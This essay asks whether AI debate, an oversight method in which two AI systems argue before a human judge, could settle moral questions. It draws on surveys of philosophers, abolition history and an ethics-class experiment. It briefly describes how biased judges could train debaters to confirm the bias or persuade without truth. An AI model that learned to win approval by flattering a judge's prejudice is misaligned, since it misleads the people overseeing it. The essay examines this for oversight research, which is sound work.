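# What philosophers' lasting disagreement about ethics says about AI debate as a source of moral answers

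## What is AI debate, and why does philosophy's record bear on it?

AI debate is a method for training or supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, usually a person, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address the problem now called scalable oversight. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding answers that people approve of, which stops working once the answers become too complicated for people to assess. Debate is meant to help because a person who would never find the flaw in a long proof unaided might still recognise it when a second AI system points it out.

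Moral questions seem like a natural use for debate. *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson, 2023) observes that AI systems will have to make many important decisions about people without universal agreement on the relevant moral facts. If debate can lead a judge to the right answer on questions the judge could not settle alone, perhaps it can do so on the moral standing of animals or what people today owe future generations. Debate would then serve as a moral oracle, a procedure whose verdict on a moral question people accept as the answer, or use as a training signal, without an independent check.

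Philosophers have argued about moral questions for over two thousand years, and they still disagree on the central ones. Their debate is the longest test of moral argument so far, and at first glance the result is discouraging.

### How the game works

In the simplest version, both debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, so whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. Nobody assigns the sides, so neither debater has to defend the weaker case, as someone must in a courtroom or a school debating contest. The two may even open with the same answer.

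Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. They never discuss beaches or air fares. But if both are strong debaters, each has already chosen the line of argument most likely to win, so Alice's defeat is evidence that she would have lost on the others too. The judge therefore has to follow only one branch of an enormous tree of possible arguments. In theory, with perfect debaters and a judge who makes no errors, debate can solve problems far harder than any the judge could solve alone.

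The system trains by debating copies of itself, much as the game-playing program AlphaZero learned Go by playing against copies of itself. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the system's opening answer. The judges' verdicts therefore matter mainly during training, when the system learns to open with the kind of answer that judges uphold. If the judges habitually made a mistake, the system would learn to repeat it in its answers.

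The case for debate depends on the 2018 paper's claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is so, a debater whose only goal is to win does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) state the resulting hypothesis that optimal play produces true and useful answers. Optimal play means that each debater makes the arguments most likely to win against the best replies.

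Neither paper claims to have established this. The one experiment from 2018 used images of handwritten digits, and the judge was a small program that saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, the program named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar each committed to a digit and then took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. Later tests with arguments in ordinary language have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.85% to 90.40%, and lowered that of another, Claude Sonnet 4, from 85.26% to 78.95%. The drop narrowly misses the usual threshold of statistical significance, and these figures are not corrected for what the judges already believed.

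### Why moral questions are a hard case

Those percentages could be measured because somebody knew which digit was in the image. Disputed moral questions have no agreed answers to check against. Irving and Askell acknowledge this difficulty. Debate is meant for problems with no other source of truth, since developers would train directly on such a source if they had one, but without it nobody can measure whether debate got the answers right. They propose starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not, then working up to questions of value. We would still have to extrapolate from success on the earlier questions to the later ones. A reader of *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the British government's AI Security Institute, raised the same problem about a theoretical result that tolerates a small rate of human error,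 asking how anyone would check that rate on questions without known answers.

Most debate experiments have used questions with known answers, where a debater is lying if it defends the wrong one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) instead uses subjective questions, some of them moral, for which neither the judge nor the debaters have access to the correct answer. The closest an experiment on such questions can come to measuring lying is to test what happens when a debater argues against its own view.

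The judge's ignorance is a second, subtler difficulty, because debate is designed for judges who know less than the debaters. Bob can know far more than the traveller about passports and still win honestly, since the dispute narrows to something the traveller can check. Now suppose the question is whether it is wrong to eat farmed fish. One debater says it is, because the fish suffer. The other denies that fish feel pain, and the first cites the physiology. Up to this point, the debate works like the one about the holiday. Then the second debater replies that even if fish feel pain, their pain counts for very little compared with a human interest. No document settles that. The judge can hear more arguments of the same sort or fall back on what they already thought about animals. Irving and Askell remark that nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin flip before a judge who never sees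 the coin. It is at least an open question whether the judge of a moral debate can check anything that would settle it.

Irving and colleagues worry that judges will show belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already like its conclusion. They allow that someone could believe in debate for telling cats from dogs while doubting that it would move people away from mistaken moral sentiments. The 2019 paper describes debate as an amplifier. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when a debater exposes the bias may reach unbiased verdicts, but a judge who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed will train debaters to confirm it. The paper offers a guess that debate helps above some threshold of judging ability and harms below it. It leaves open which side people fall on, and adds that the threshold might differ from question to question.

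Moral cases also tend to depend on many overlapping considerations that have to be weighed together, whereas a debate follows one line of argument. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives this as a reason debate may fail on "fuzzy" tasks in general, since existing protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

Theorists mostly set these troubles aside at the start. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the field's usual assumption that a mathematical function encodes "our true preferences" and is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI system. In ethics, much of the dispute is about whether any such function exists and whose preferences it would encode. The newest protocol, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), has guarantees only for "sufficiently stable" problems, roughly those whose answer does not flip when the probabilities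 that go into it shift slightly. A moral question on which the considerations are closely balanced may well not qualify.

Some of debate's main advocates do not propose it for moral questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines the argument a developer would have to make to show that a system trained by debate is safe. In UK AISI's online edition, the system answers questions about AI research and development, excluding any that involve value judgements, partly to keep to questions on which human error is less systematic. Using debate to answer moral questions is therefore more ambitious than what these researchers are now attempting.

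### What Irving and Askell say about values

The 2019 paper gives the fullest early account of what debate should aim at on questions of value, and UK AISI still takes its research problems about human judges from it. The paper defines alignment as AI systems reliably doing what humans want, and distinguishes this from doing what is good in some objective and universal sense. It leaves the question of whether anything is good in that sense to philosophers, noting only that such a good is not yet available as a target for training.

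However, what people say they want can differ from what they actually want, because they have biases, lack specialist knowledge and run out of time. Irving and Askell therefore suggest aiming for the answer a person would give if they had those biases pointed out, had access to all the knowledge in the world and could think for as long as they liked. They call this reflective equilibrium. In philosophy, the term names the state in which a person's principles and judgments about particular cases fit together after full reflection. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong, but also that one should lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding, would have to give up one of those beliefs to reach it. Irving and Askell are somewhat cautious about the idea because it is unclear whether human judgment, which relies on heuristics and emotion as well as reasoning, settles into any such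 state.

They expect individuals and cultures to keep disagreeing about which actions are good or bad, even at reflective equilibrium. An aligned system should notice when a question depends on such a disagreement, then either choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right or hand the question back for further human deliberation. Sometimes there is no time to deliberate, as in their example of a driver whose brakes have failed and who must swerve one way or the other. For long-term safety, they think inaction is usually available as a fallback. Delay may not be the best choice, but it leaves the world roughly where it would be without a powerful AI system.

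This proposal therefore predicts lasting disagreement among philosophers, so that disagreement does not count against it. The record still matters, because if most of the moral questions worth asking hinge on disagreement, the fallback will be in use most of the time. A system also has to detect such questions, and a debate transcript that names a winner may not reveal them. Irving and colleagues let a debater argue that a question cannot be resolved, and would instruct the judge to reward this when the debater makes the case for it. They concede that the balance is delicate, because debate is useless if the best strategy is always to claim that nobody can know the answer.

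### The inference from philosophy's record

The pessimistic argument about a moral oracle runs as follows.

1. Philosophy is a long adversarial argument, in which people propose answers and others attack them.
2. This argument has not converged on the central questions of ethics.
3. So adversarial argument does not find moral truth.
4. So AI debate, which is adversarial argument, will not find it either.

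Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) gives the best-known version of the analogy in premise 1. Dai, who writes on the philosophical side of AI safety, compares philosophy to an endless game of debate. He contrasts it with mathematics, where a proof settles the matter, perhaps after another round or two of finding and fixing flaws. He suggests that no fixed number of rounds may be enough for philosophy. The analogy may not be close, since philosophers have no judge and no final round, and one philosopher's win is not simply another's loss. Their profession may also reward new objections more than settled results, in which case they keep arguing for reasons that have little to do with ethics (the institutional explanation of the disagreement).

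Premise 2 is a claim about history, and surveys of philosophers can partly test it. *Can AI do philosophy?*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that philosophers have settled more than people give them credit for. Its examples include the falsity of logical positivism, the doctrine that a statement is meaningful only if experience can verify it or it is true by definition, and the failure of average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average wellbeing per person. In both cases, philosophers rejected an answer, which is much easier than agreeing on one.

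The argument depends mostly on the step from 2 to 3, which is only as good as its account of why philosophers disagree. Perhaps humans lack the time, ability or impartiality to follow the arguments to their end. On this limited-debaters explanation, the record shows the weakness of the arguers and doesn't count against argument itself. Or perhaps people start from different intuitions, values and standards of evidence, and argument only works out what these imply. In that case, better arguers would still disagree, but more clearly. On a no-single-answer explanation, the disputed questions have no one true answer, and 3 holds because there was no such answer to find.

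Dai adds a possibility that fits none of these neatly. He borrows from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber the idea of a machine that can revise its output any number of times. The machine counts as solving a problem if it eventually stops revising at the right answer, but observers can't tell whether the latest revision was the last. If philosophy is like that, it may be on its way to moral truth, and 3 is false, but it would still be a poor source of moral answers.

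The move from 3 to 4 assumes that AI debate resembles philosophy in the respects that matter. But AI debate has a judge, a last statement and debaters trained to win, and the 2018 hypothesis concerns optimal play, which no human philosopher has achieved. These differences might make debate better or worse than philosophy at finding moral answers. The word "truth" is also ambiguous. It could mean what a judge would think at reflective equilibrium or objective moral truth. Debate could identify the first perfectly even if conclusion 4 is correct about the second.

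### Three things convergence can mean

People who say that philosophers have not converged usually mean that they have not come to agree. Convergence in this sense means that separate parties move towards the same answer, whether or not that answer is true. Some AI methods are designed to produce it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which models examine the evidence together until they reach consensus or isolate the crux of their dispute. The paper reports that non-expert judges were 62.1% accurate with this method, against 49.2% with standard debate. Standard debate doesn't require the debaters to agree, and agreement can come easily when it does occur, since both may be copies of one model.

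A debate can also converge by reaching verdict stability, which means that the verdict stays the same when rounds are added, the debaters improve or the judge changes. Irving and colleagues require part of this. By the final statement, further argument should no longer persuade the judge, and if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side, "the model is not working." They propose to measure this by asking for the judge's opinion at several points during the debate. The test needs no answer key, so it is one of the few that researchers can already apply to moral debates.

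A stable verdict can still be false. A judge with an immovable prejudice gives stable verdicts, and a panel that shares the prejudice will give the same verdicts even when its members change places. Instability also doesn't prove that there is no truth to find, as Schmidhuber's machine shows.

Lasting disagreement is harder to see in AI debate than in philosophy, because a judge always returns a verdict, whereas two philosophers who cannot agree visibly have no result. If whatever keeps philosophers from agreeing also affects AI debate, it will make the verdicts unstable. A judge might say yes after four rounds and no after eight, or judges from different cultures might reach opposite verdicts on the same question. Someone who runs each debate once, before one judge, will not see this instability.

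## How far do philosophers disagree about ethics, and has the gap narrowed?

The pessimistic argument depends on the claim that philosophers have not converged on the central questions of ethics. Most people who make that claim rely on impressions, and philosophers are poor judges of what their own profession believes. In 2009, David Bourget and David Chalmers, who edit the online philosophy index PhilPapers, surveyed philosophers about their views and asked them to guess the results. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2013) reports that individual guesses were typically quite inaccurate, and that the profession as a whole misjudged how popular several important positions were. Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020 with more people and more questions, so there are now figures for how far philosophers disagree and how much that changed in eleven years.

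### Who answered, and what the percentages count

For the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers invited all 1,972 regular faculty members of 99 leading philosophy departments, nearly all in English-speaking countries. Of those invited, 931 (47%) answered the 30 questions, five of which were about ethics. The 2020 survey, which Bourget and Chalmers (2023) describe in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, went to 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. This larger group included members of many smaller departments, as well as philosophers elsewhere in the world who publish in English. Everyone answered 40 of the survey's 100 questions, including the original 30, and each of the other 60 went to a random sixth of the respondents. Respondents could also answer the rest, and 925 answered all 100.

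Each question offered short labels, such as "moral realism or moral anti-realism". Respondents could accept a label or lean toward it, and the published percentages combine the two. A figure of 62% for moral realism therefore includes people who find it only slightly more plausible than the alternative. Respondents could also reject every option, call the question unclear, remain undecided or say that there is no fact of the matter, and all of these count as "other". The 2020 form also let people endorse several options, so some totals exceed 100%. The main 2020 figures leave out anyone who skipped a question or did not know the issue well enough to answer.

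### Where philosophers split and where they mostly agree

Philosophers are most divided over normative ethics, the general theory of what makes actions right or wrong. Consequentialists judge actions by their outcomes. Deontologists hold that some duties bind us even when breaking them would produce a better outcome. Virtue ethicists ask what a person of good character would do. In 2020, 37.0% of respondents accepted or leaned toward virtue ethics, 32.1% deontology and 30.6% consequentialism, so no theory came close to a majority. About 15% gave a combined answer. If we count only the people who chose a single theory, the figures are 25.0%, 19.7% and 21.4%.

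Philosophers agree more about what kind of thing morality is. Moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, made up 62.1% of respondents, and anti-realists 26.1%. A larger majority, 69.3%, favoured cognitivism, the view that moral judgments are beliefs and can be true or false, while 20.7% favoured non-cognitivism, the view that they express something else, such as approval or disapproval. The no-single-answer explanation of philosophers' disagreement is therefore a minority opinion among the respondents, at least in the sweeping form that denies moral facts altogether.

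The realist majority divides, however, when respondents choose among more specific views. About a thousand answered a second question on the nature of morality. Of these, 31.6% chose naturalist realism, on which moral facts are part of the natural world; 26.6% chose non-naturalism, on which they are facts of a separate kind; and 20.8% chose constructivism, on which moral truths come from the attitudes or procedures of those who reason about them. Another 10.6% chose expressivism, a form of non-cognitivism, and 5.3% chose error theory, on which moral claims are meant to state truths but never do. So most philosophers think there is a moral truth to find, but they disagree about what sort of thing it is.

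Philosophers who disagree about theories can still agree about particular cases. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. Of the respondents, 63.4% would switch it and 13.3% would not. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Only 22.0% would push him, and 56.0% would not. (Answers to the first case depend somewhat on whether people have already seen the second.) The number of deaths is the same in both cases, so most philosophers cannot simply be counting lives. Twice as many respondents would switch the trolley as accept consequentialism, the theory that most obviously recommends switching, so many of them must have reached the same verdict from different theories.

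Philosophers agree much more on some applied questions than on others. Most respondents (81.7%) consider first-trimester abortion permissible when there are no special circumstances, while 13.1% consider it impermissible. Capital punishment is impermissible according to 75.1% and permissible according to 17.7%. On eating animals, 48.0% chose omnivorism, which permits eating both meat and animal products such as milk. Another 26.5% chose vegetarianism, which rules out meat, and 18.4% chose veganism, which rules out both. Respondents are therefore close to evenly split on whether eating meat is permissible.

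The majority on abortion is surprisingly large. It slightly exceeds the 79.5% who accept non-sceptical realism about the external world, roughly the view that there is a world outside our minds and that we can know about it. Abortion is probably not the easier question, since the wider public argues about it and hardly ever about whether the external world exists.

The makeup of the profession may explain part of this. Two thirds of the respondents are atheists, and belief in God has one of the survey's strongest correlations with opinion on abortion, at −0.65 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Nationality has a weaker link with opinion on capital punishment, which Americans were somewhat more likely to accept and continental Europeans somewhat less. If more philosophers were religious, the majority view on abortion might well be different even if no one had found a new argument.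 But the correlation does not show what causes what. Someone who reasoned their way out of religion may have reconsidered abortion as a result, in which case argument did produce the majority, though indirectly. Given these figures, a lopsided result alone should not be treated as evidence that argument has settled the question.

### What changed between 2009 and 2020

We can track only the 30 questions that appeared in both surveys, which leaves out the footbridge case, abortion, capital punishment and eating animals. Bourget and Chalmers make two main comparisons on those 30 questions. The first compares the 2009 results with those of 648 respondents from 100 similar departments in 2020. It can't separate changes of mind from changes in who works in those departments and who chose to reply. The second follows the members of the 2009 target group who answered both surveys. For each answer,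 the table gives the percentage who chose only that answer.

| Answer | Similar departments, 2009 | Similar departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 25.9 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 20.8 |
| Consequentialism | 23.6 | 21.3 | 29.4 | 23.7 |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2 | 18.2 | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| Moral realism | 56.4 | 59.9 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
| Moral anti-realism | 27.7 | 25.8 | 30.6 | 27.6 |
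| Cognitivism | 65.7 | 63.4 | 69.1 | 62.9 |
| Non-cognitivism | 17.0 | 17.6 | 16.6 | 18.7 |
| Switch the trolley | 68.2 | 66.2 | 74.8 | 67.4 |
| Don't switch | 7.6 | 11.9 | 6.2 | 10.7 |

Among the people who answered in both 2009 and 2020, the gap between the most and least popular ethical theories narrowed from 13.4 percentage points to 5.0, as the leader lost ground and all three theories became nearly level. This is the opposite of convergence, because if philosophers were coming to agree on a theory, one of the three would be pulling ahead of the others. The majorities for cognitivism and for switching the trolley also shrank. Moral realism is the only one of these positions whose lead grew, and it grew only slightly.

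Some of the falls in the table come from the 2020 form, which made it easier to endorse several answers and so reduced the share of people choosing any one answer alone. Bourget and Chalmers therefore prefer a measure they call swing, which is the change between surveys in an answer's percentage minus the average percentage for all answers to that question. According to PhilPeople, the site that hosts the results, this cancels out any rise or fall that all the answers share. When there are two options, the swing is half the change in the gap between them. Moral realism gained 2.7 points of swing in the similar departments and 2.2 among people who answered both surveys, so the small rise does not seem to come only from new respondents.

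The two comparisons give different results for consequentialism. The swing against it was 4.0 points among the people who answered both surveys, but only 0.5 in the similar departments. Perhaps the younger philosophers who joined were friendlier to it, or perhaps the 2020 survey drew a different mix of respondents, since the response rate in these departments fell from 47% in 2009 to 27% in 2020. The people who answered both times were also more likely to be consequentialists to begin with (29.4% in 2009, against 23.6% of all respondents that year).

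Most swings among the same people, across all 30 questions, were under two points. Bourget and Chalmers take this to support the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views. That may be true, but swing measures only net change. If a tenth of philosophers abandoned deontology for consequentialism and another tenth went the other way, the swing would be zero. The small swings show only that the profession as a whole barely moved. Ethics moved more than most of philosophy, but not in a direction that supports optimism about the gap narrowing. Four of the ten largest swings among the same people were on ethical questions, and the largest, 5.9 points, was toward not switching the trolley.

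Philosophers' opinions on eating animals could be shifting as younger philosophers replace older ones. Younger respondents in 2020 were more likely to favour veganism, with a correlation of 0.27, the strongest between age and any answer to the main questions. People may instead relax their views about food as they get older. The 2009 survey had no question on the subject, so there is nothing to compare the 2020 result with until someone asks again.

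### Do specialists in ethics agree more?

If philosophers disagree because they have not had time to follow the arguments to their end, those who have spent longest on a question should agree more than the rest, and to some extent they do. Excluding "other" answers, 87.8% of specialists in normative ethics would switch the trolley, compared with 82.1% of other philosophers, and 24.2% would push the man off the footbridge, compared with 29.4%. These specialists are also more united in thinking that morality rests on general principles and does not have to be judged case by case (75.9% against 58.6%). Among specialists in meta-ethics, which studies the nature of moral claims, 83.0% favour cognitivism, compared with 76.8% of other philosophers.

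Specialists in normative ethics have something like a favourite theory, deontology. In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers found that among philosophers who picked one of the three theories, 50.1% of these specialists chose deontology, compared with 36.1% of other philosophers. Virtue ethics was much less popular with the specialists. In 2020, when people could choose more than one theory, the figures for deontology were 48.7% and 37.2%. Specialists agree more than the profession at large, but about half of them still don't choose the most popular theory.

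On other questions, specialists are no closer together than other philosophers. Bourget and Chalmers list no statistically significant gap between the two groups on moral realism. On the more specific question of what morality is, meta-ethicists are more likely than others to be non-naturalists (39.2% against 28.5%) and also more likely to be expressivists (16.3% against 11.3%). Non-naturalists think that moral judgments describe a special kind of fact, whereas expressivists think that they do not describe facts at all. On eating animals, specialists lean the opposite way from other philosophers but don't agree with each other much more. Among applied ethicists, 40.6% favour omnivorism, so most of those with a settled answer think that eating meat is wrong, whereas 55.1% of other philosophers favour omnivorism.

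This may be the result of studying the arguments about animals properly, but someone who already thinks eating meat is wrong also has a good reason to take up applied ethics. In one of the two largest gaps in the survey, 77.8% of philosophers of religion are theists, against 17.0% of other philosophers, and many of those theists probably chose the field because they already believed. Bourget and Chalmers note that their data cannot show whether specialising changes people's views or their views lead them to specialise. Following the same philosophers from graduate school onwards could help to separate the two, though a change of mind in graduate school might be due as much to the teachers as to the arguments.

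### Questions that drop off the list

The surveys cover a fairly narrow group. In 2020, 1,430 of the 1,785 respondents placed themselves in the analytic tradition, the style of philosophy dominant in English-speaking universities, and 1,004 worked in the United States. Bourget and Chalmers included no questions from non-Western traditions because they could not find any that were both familiar to enough respondents and suited to multiple choice. If philosophers disagree mainly because of their starting points, a survey with more Confucian, Buddhist and Islamic philosophers might find wider divisions.

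The labels are also coarse, as Bourget and Chalmers admit, though they argue that longer descriptions would have introduced their own ambiguities. The surveys would count two deontologists as agreeing even if they disagree about whether one may lie to a murderer, and would count a deontologist and a virtue ethicist as disagreeing even if they agree on nearly everything one ought to do. The eleven years between the two surveys is also a short time in an argument that has lasted two thousand years.

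A more serious problem is that the choice of questions favours disagreement. Bourget and Chalmers drew the 2009 questions from "widely discussed topics within analytic philosophy", and philosophers usually stop discussing a topic widely once nearly everyone agrees about it. Neither survey asked whether slavery is permissible, though Aristotle defended the view that some people are slaves by nature against critics who held that slavery was contrary to nature and rested on force. If each generation surveys only the questions it still disputes, it will always find philosophers divided, no matter how many questions earlier generations settled. Anyone who cites the surveys as proof that moral argument makes no progress has to answer this objection.

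The selection effect explains only part of the apparent lack of convergence. A question can also drop off the list of disputed questions because people got bored with it, or because something other than argument settled it. Some questions have never dropped off. Philosophers in Aristotle's time disputed whether pleasure is the only good, and 12.7% of survey respondents in 2020 still accepted or leaned toward hedonism or a similar account of well-being. The questions that have left the list tend to concern particular practices, while those that remain tend to concern theory. So the claim that philosophers have not converged on the central questions of ethics holds up reasonably well if "central" means theoretical, but much less well if it includes practical questions such as whether slavery is permissible.

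### Did argument end slavery?

Slavery is the clearest case of moral agreement replacing disagreement. In 1750 it was legal throughout the European empires in the Americas, and respectable people defended it. Britain outlawed the slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed the act that ended slavery in most of its empire. The United States abolished slavery in 1865 and Brazil did so in 1888. Slavery still exists illegally, but hardly anyone now defends it in public.

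There is a good case that argument contributed to this. In 1785 the University of Cambridge set a Latin essay competition on whether it is lawful to enslave people against their will. Thomas Clarkson, a student there, entered hoping to win, and did. But while researching the essay he came to believe what he had written, and he spent much of the rest of his life gathering evidence against the slave trade and organising the campaign to end it. By 1792 Parliament was receiving hundreds of petitions. Clarkson is only one example, but his story closely matches the hope behind AI debate, that someone who argues to win will end up with the truth.

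In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gives argument a smaller part in moral change. He looks at the end of duelling in Britain, footbinding in China and Atlantic slavery, and finds that the main arguments against each practice were familiar long before people gave it up. In his view, the connection between the practice and honour changed. British working people came to see slavery as an insult to labour, and so to everyone who worked with their hands. Many Britons also felt that the slave trade disgraced their country. Appiah does not dismiss the moral arguments, but he claims they were not enough to move people until the practices also seemed dishonourable.

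Historians have proposed other causes of abolition that have even less to do with argument. Eric Williams, in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), argued that Britain gave up slavery because its sugar colonies were declining. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that those colonies were still thriving when Parliament ended the slave trade. Enslaved people also revolted, in Saint-Domingue from 1791 and in Jamaica in 1831, less than two years before the British act, which made slavery harder to maintain.

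I don't think we need to choose one cause to draw a lesson for the argument about philosophy, and Appiah's account doesn't require us to either.

Suppose he is right that the case against slavery was sound and well known long before most people accepted it. Then argument alone did not produce the eventual agreement, and abolition does not prove that argument finds moral truth. But the earlier disagreement doesn't show that the arguments were bad either, because the case was as good in 1700 as it was in 1850. A judge who could have assessed it fairly in 1700 would have reached the right verdict more than a century before Parliament did.

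### An ethics class and the campus restaurants

Appiah's account raises doubt about whether moral arguments alone change what people do. History cannot easily settle this, because we can't observe what would have happened in the 1790s without the pamphlets. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested the question experimentally, on a smaller scale, at a university in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020).

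The researchers assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or, as a control, the ethics of giving to charity. Students in each group read a philosophy article on their topic, could watch a related video, and then discussed the topic for 50 minutes in a small class with a teaching assistant. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire. For 495 of the students, the researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from before and after the class. The receipts matter because students who have just taken a class on meat may well say they are eating less of it even if they aren't.

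Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% before the class to 45% afterwards in the meat-ethics group, and stayed at 52% in the control group. In the meat-ethics group, 43% agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% in the control group.

A fall of seven percentage points is large for one reading and one discussion, but the study did not show which part of the teaching caused it. Footage of a factory farm can put someone off meat without giving them an argument. In a follow-up published in 2021, the same researchers had all the students read and discuss the article but showed the video to only half of them. Opinion shifted by about the same amount in both groups, which suggests that the reading and discussion were enough to change minds, although the video may have contributed to the change in purchases.

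So argument can change what people do, at least for a few weeks and when the change is as easy as ordering a different meal. But the students did not hear two equally matched sides, and a skilful article defending meat might have moved them the other way. The experiment measured whether the students were persuaded and could not test whether they were right.

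## Does lasting disagreement show that argument misses moral truth?

David Chalmers, who ran the two surveys of philosophers with David Bourget, accepts that philosophers make progress. But in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers (2014) argues that they have converged much less on the true answers to their big questions than mathematicians and natural scientists have on theirs. Philosophy's big questions include how the mind relates to the body, whether there is a god and what the fundamental principles of morality are.

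To keep the comparison fair, Chalmers proposes to take the questions that people thought were big at the start of some period, such as 1809 to 2009, and to ask how much closer together the answers were at the end. Starting from today's big questions would bias the result, because they are the ones still in dispute. Nobody surveyed philosophers in 1809, so he uses two later lists instead. The first is the 23 unsolved problems that the mathematician David Hilbert set out in 1900. Mathematicians have since clearly solved about ten of them and partly solved another seven. The second is the set of problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of these, and they have come close on almost none.

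The two lists are not well matched, because Hilbert was choosing problems for specialists to solve, whereas Russell was introducing general readers to old puzzles, few of them about ethics. Chalmers allows that philosophers may have settled some moral and political questions, such as whether all people are equal, but adds that their agreement reflects agreement in society at large. If so, philosophers have made somewhat more progress on moral questions than the comparison with Hilbert suggests, though not through argument alone.

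### Premises that anyone can deny

In Chalmers's view, mathematicians and scientists have methods that compel agreement. They start from axioms or observations that nearly everyone accepts and reach surprising conclusions. Philosophers would like to do the same, but their arguments for surprising conclusions almost always include a premise that opponents can reject without much embarrassment.

Peter Singer's 1972 argument about famine relief, for example, starts from the premise that if people can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it. Deaths from hunger are very bad, and money can prevent them. So people in rich countries ought to give away most of what they spend on luxuries, and perhaps much more. Many readers accept the first premise until they see what it implies. Then they decide that the duty to help strangers must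 have a limit, and reject the premise. Singer infers the conclusion from his premises, while his critics infer that the first premise is false because the conclusion is false, and both inferences are valid. Singer's critics lose little respect among philosophers for reasoning this way, whereas a chemist who denied a well-replicated measurement because it contradicted a theory would soon lose the respect of other chemists.

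Such exchanges usually end in what Chalmers calls "sophisticated disagreement". Each side learns what else it has to believe to keep its view, drops the crude versions and defends a better one. Philosophers are much better at ruling out a particular version of a theory than the whole theory. For example, utilitarians, who think that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, have long faced the objection that their theory would permit terrible acts. The objection gave them reason to abandon the simple version, and some moved to a two-level version, on which people should normally follow ordinary moral rules and calculate consequences only in special circumstances.

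An argument that fails to settle a disagreement may still be good. Chalmers calls an argument decisive if nearly everyone in a community accepts its premises and inferences, so an argument could fail that test because the people who reject it are unreasonable. Peter van Inwagen instead counts an argument as successful if it would convince ideal reasoners who began with no opinion, even with an ideal opponent there to attack it. This closely resembles AI debate with optimal play and an ideal judge. Van Inwagen doubts that any argument for a substantive philosophical thesis passes his test. Chalmers replies that human disagreement cannot establish that none does, because humans are too far from ideal. He concedes, however, that the most able philosophers seem to disagree about as much as the rest, so the disagreement is not simply due to a lack of talent within the normal human range.

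### Four explanations

Arguments don't force agreement because people can deny their premises, but Chalmers thinks this explanation is shallow, and he considers seven deeper ones. The questions that people learned to answer may have moved into new sciences. There may be no truth to agree on. Philosophers may be talking past one another, or working too far from any data. Their profession may discourage agreement, their minds may be unsuited to the questions, and natural selection may never have favoured philosophical ability. Chalmers thinks each of these may be partly right, but that even together they don't fully explain the disagreement, because most of them leave out what is special about philosophical questions. Mathematicians, for example, have the same kind of brain as philosophers and work in the same universities, yet they agree much more.

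For AI debate, the important difference between explanations is whether better debaters would help. The limited-debaters explanation offers the most hope that they would. Moral theory is hard, careers are short, and few people are indifferent to the answers. Colin McGinn and van Inwagen go further and suggest that humans are not clever enough. Van Inwagen reasons that some level of intelligence would be enough to answer the big questions. Slow progress suggests that humans are not far above that level, and it would be a coincidence if they were exactly at it, so they are probably below it. Chalmers is unconvinced, because humans seem to be just barely at the level needed for a vast range of scientific and mathematical questions, and philosophical questions may fall within that range too. He adds that if humans are below the level, they might build artificial beings who could eventually rise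 above it.

The success of mathematics counts against this explanation, since mathematicians have human limits too. Perhaps they do better because they can check a proof line by line and catch a mistake, whereas a mistake in weighing several moral considerations looks just like a difference of opinion.

The American philosopher Burton Dreben put the starting-points explanation bluntly. According to John Rawls, in a passage that Chalmers quotes, Dreben held that philosophers ultimately appeal to different "data" and that no argument can resolve their disagreement. Dreben was talking about metaphysics. He said that W. V. O. Quine never argued for physicalism, the view that everything is physical, but assumed it and worked out the rest. The explanation fits ethics at least as well. One person finds it obvious that a stranger's child matters as much as their own, while another finds it obvious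 that parents may put their own children first. Each thinks that a moral theory has to respect what they find obvious. Even if they were both more intelligent, they might still have no way to decide which intuition to trust.

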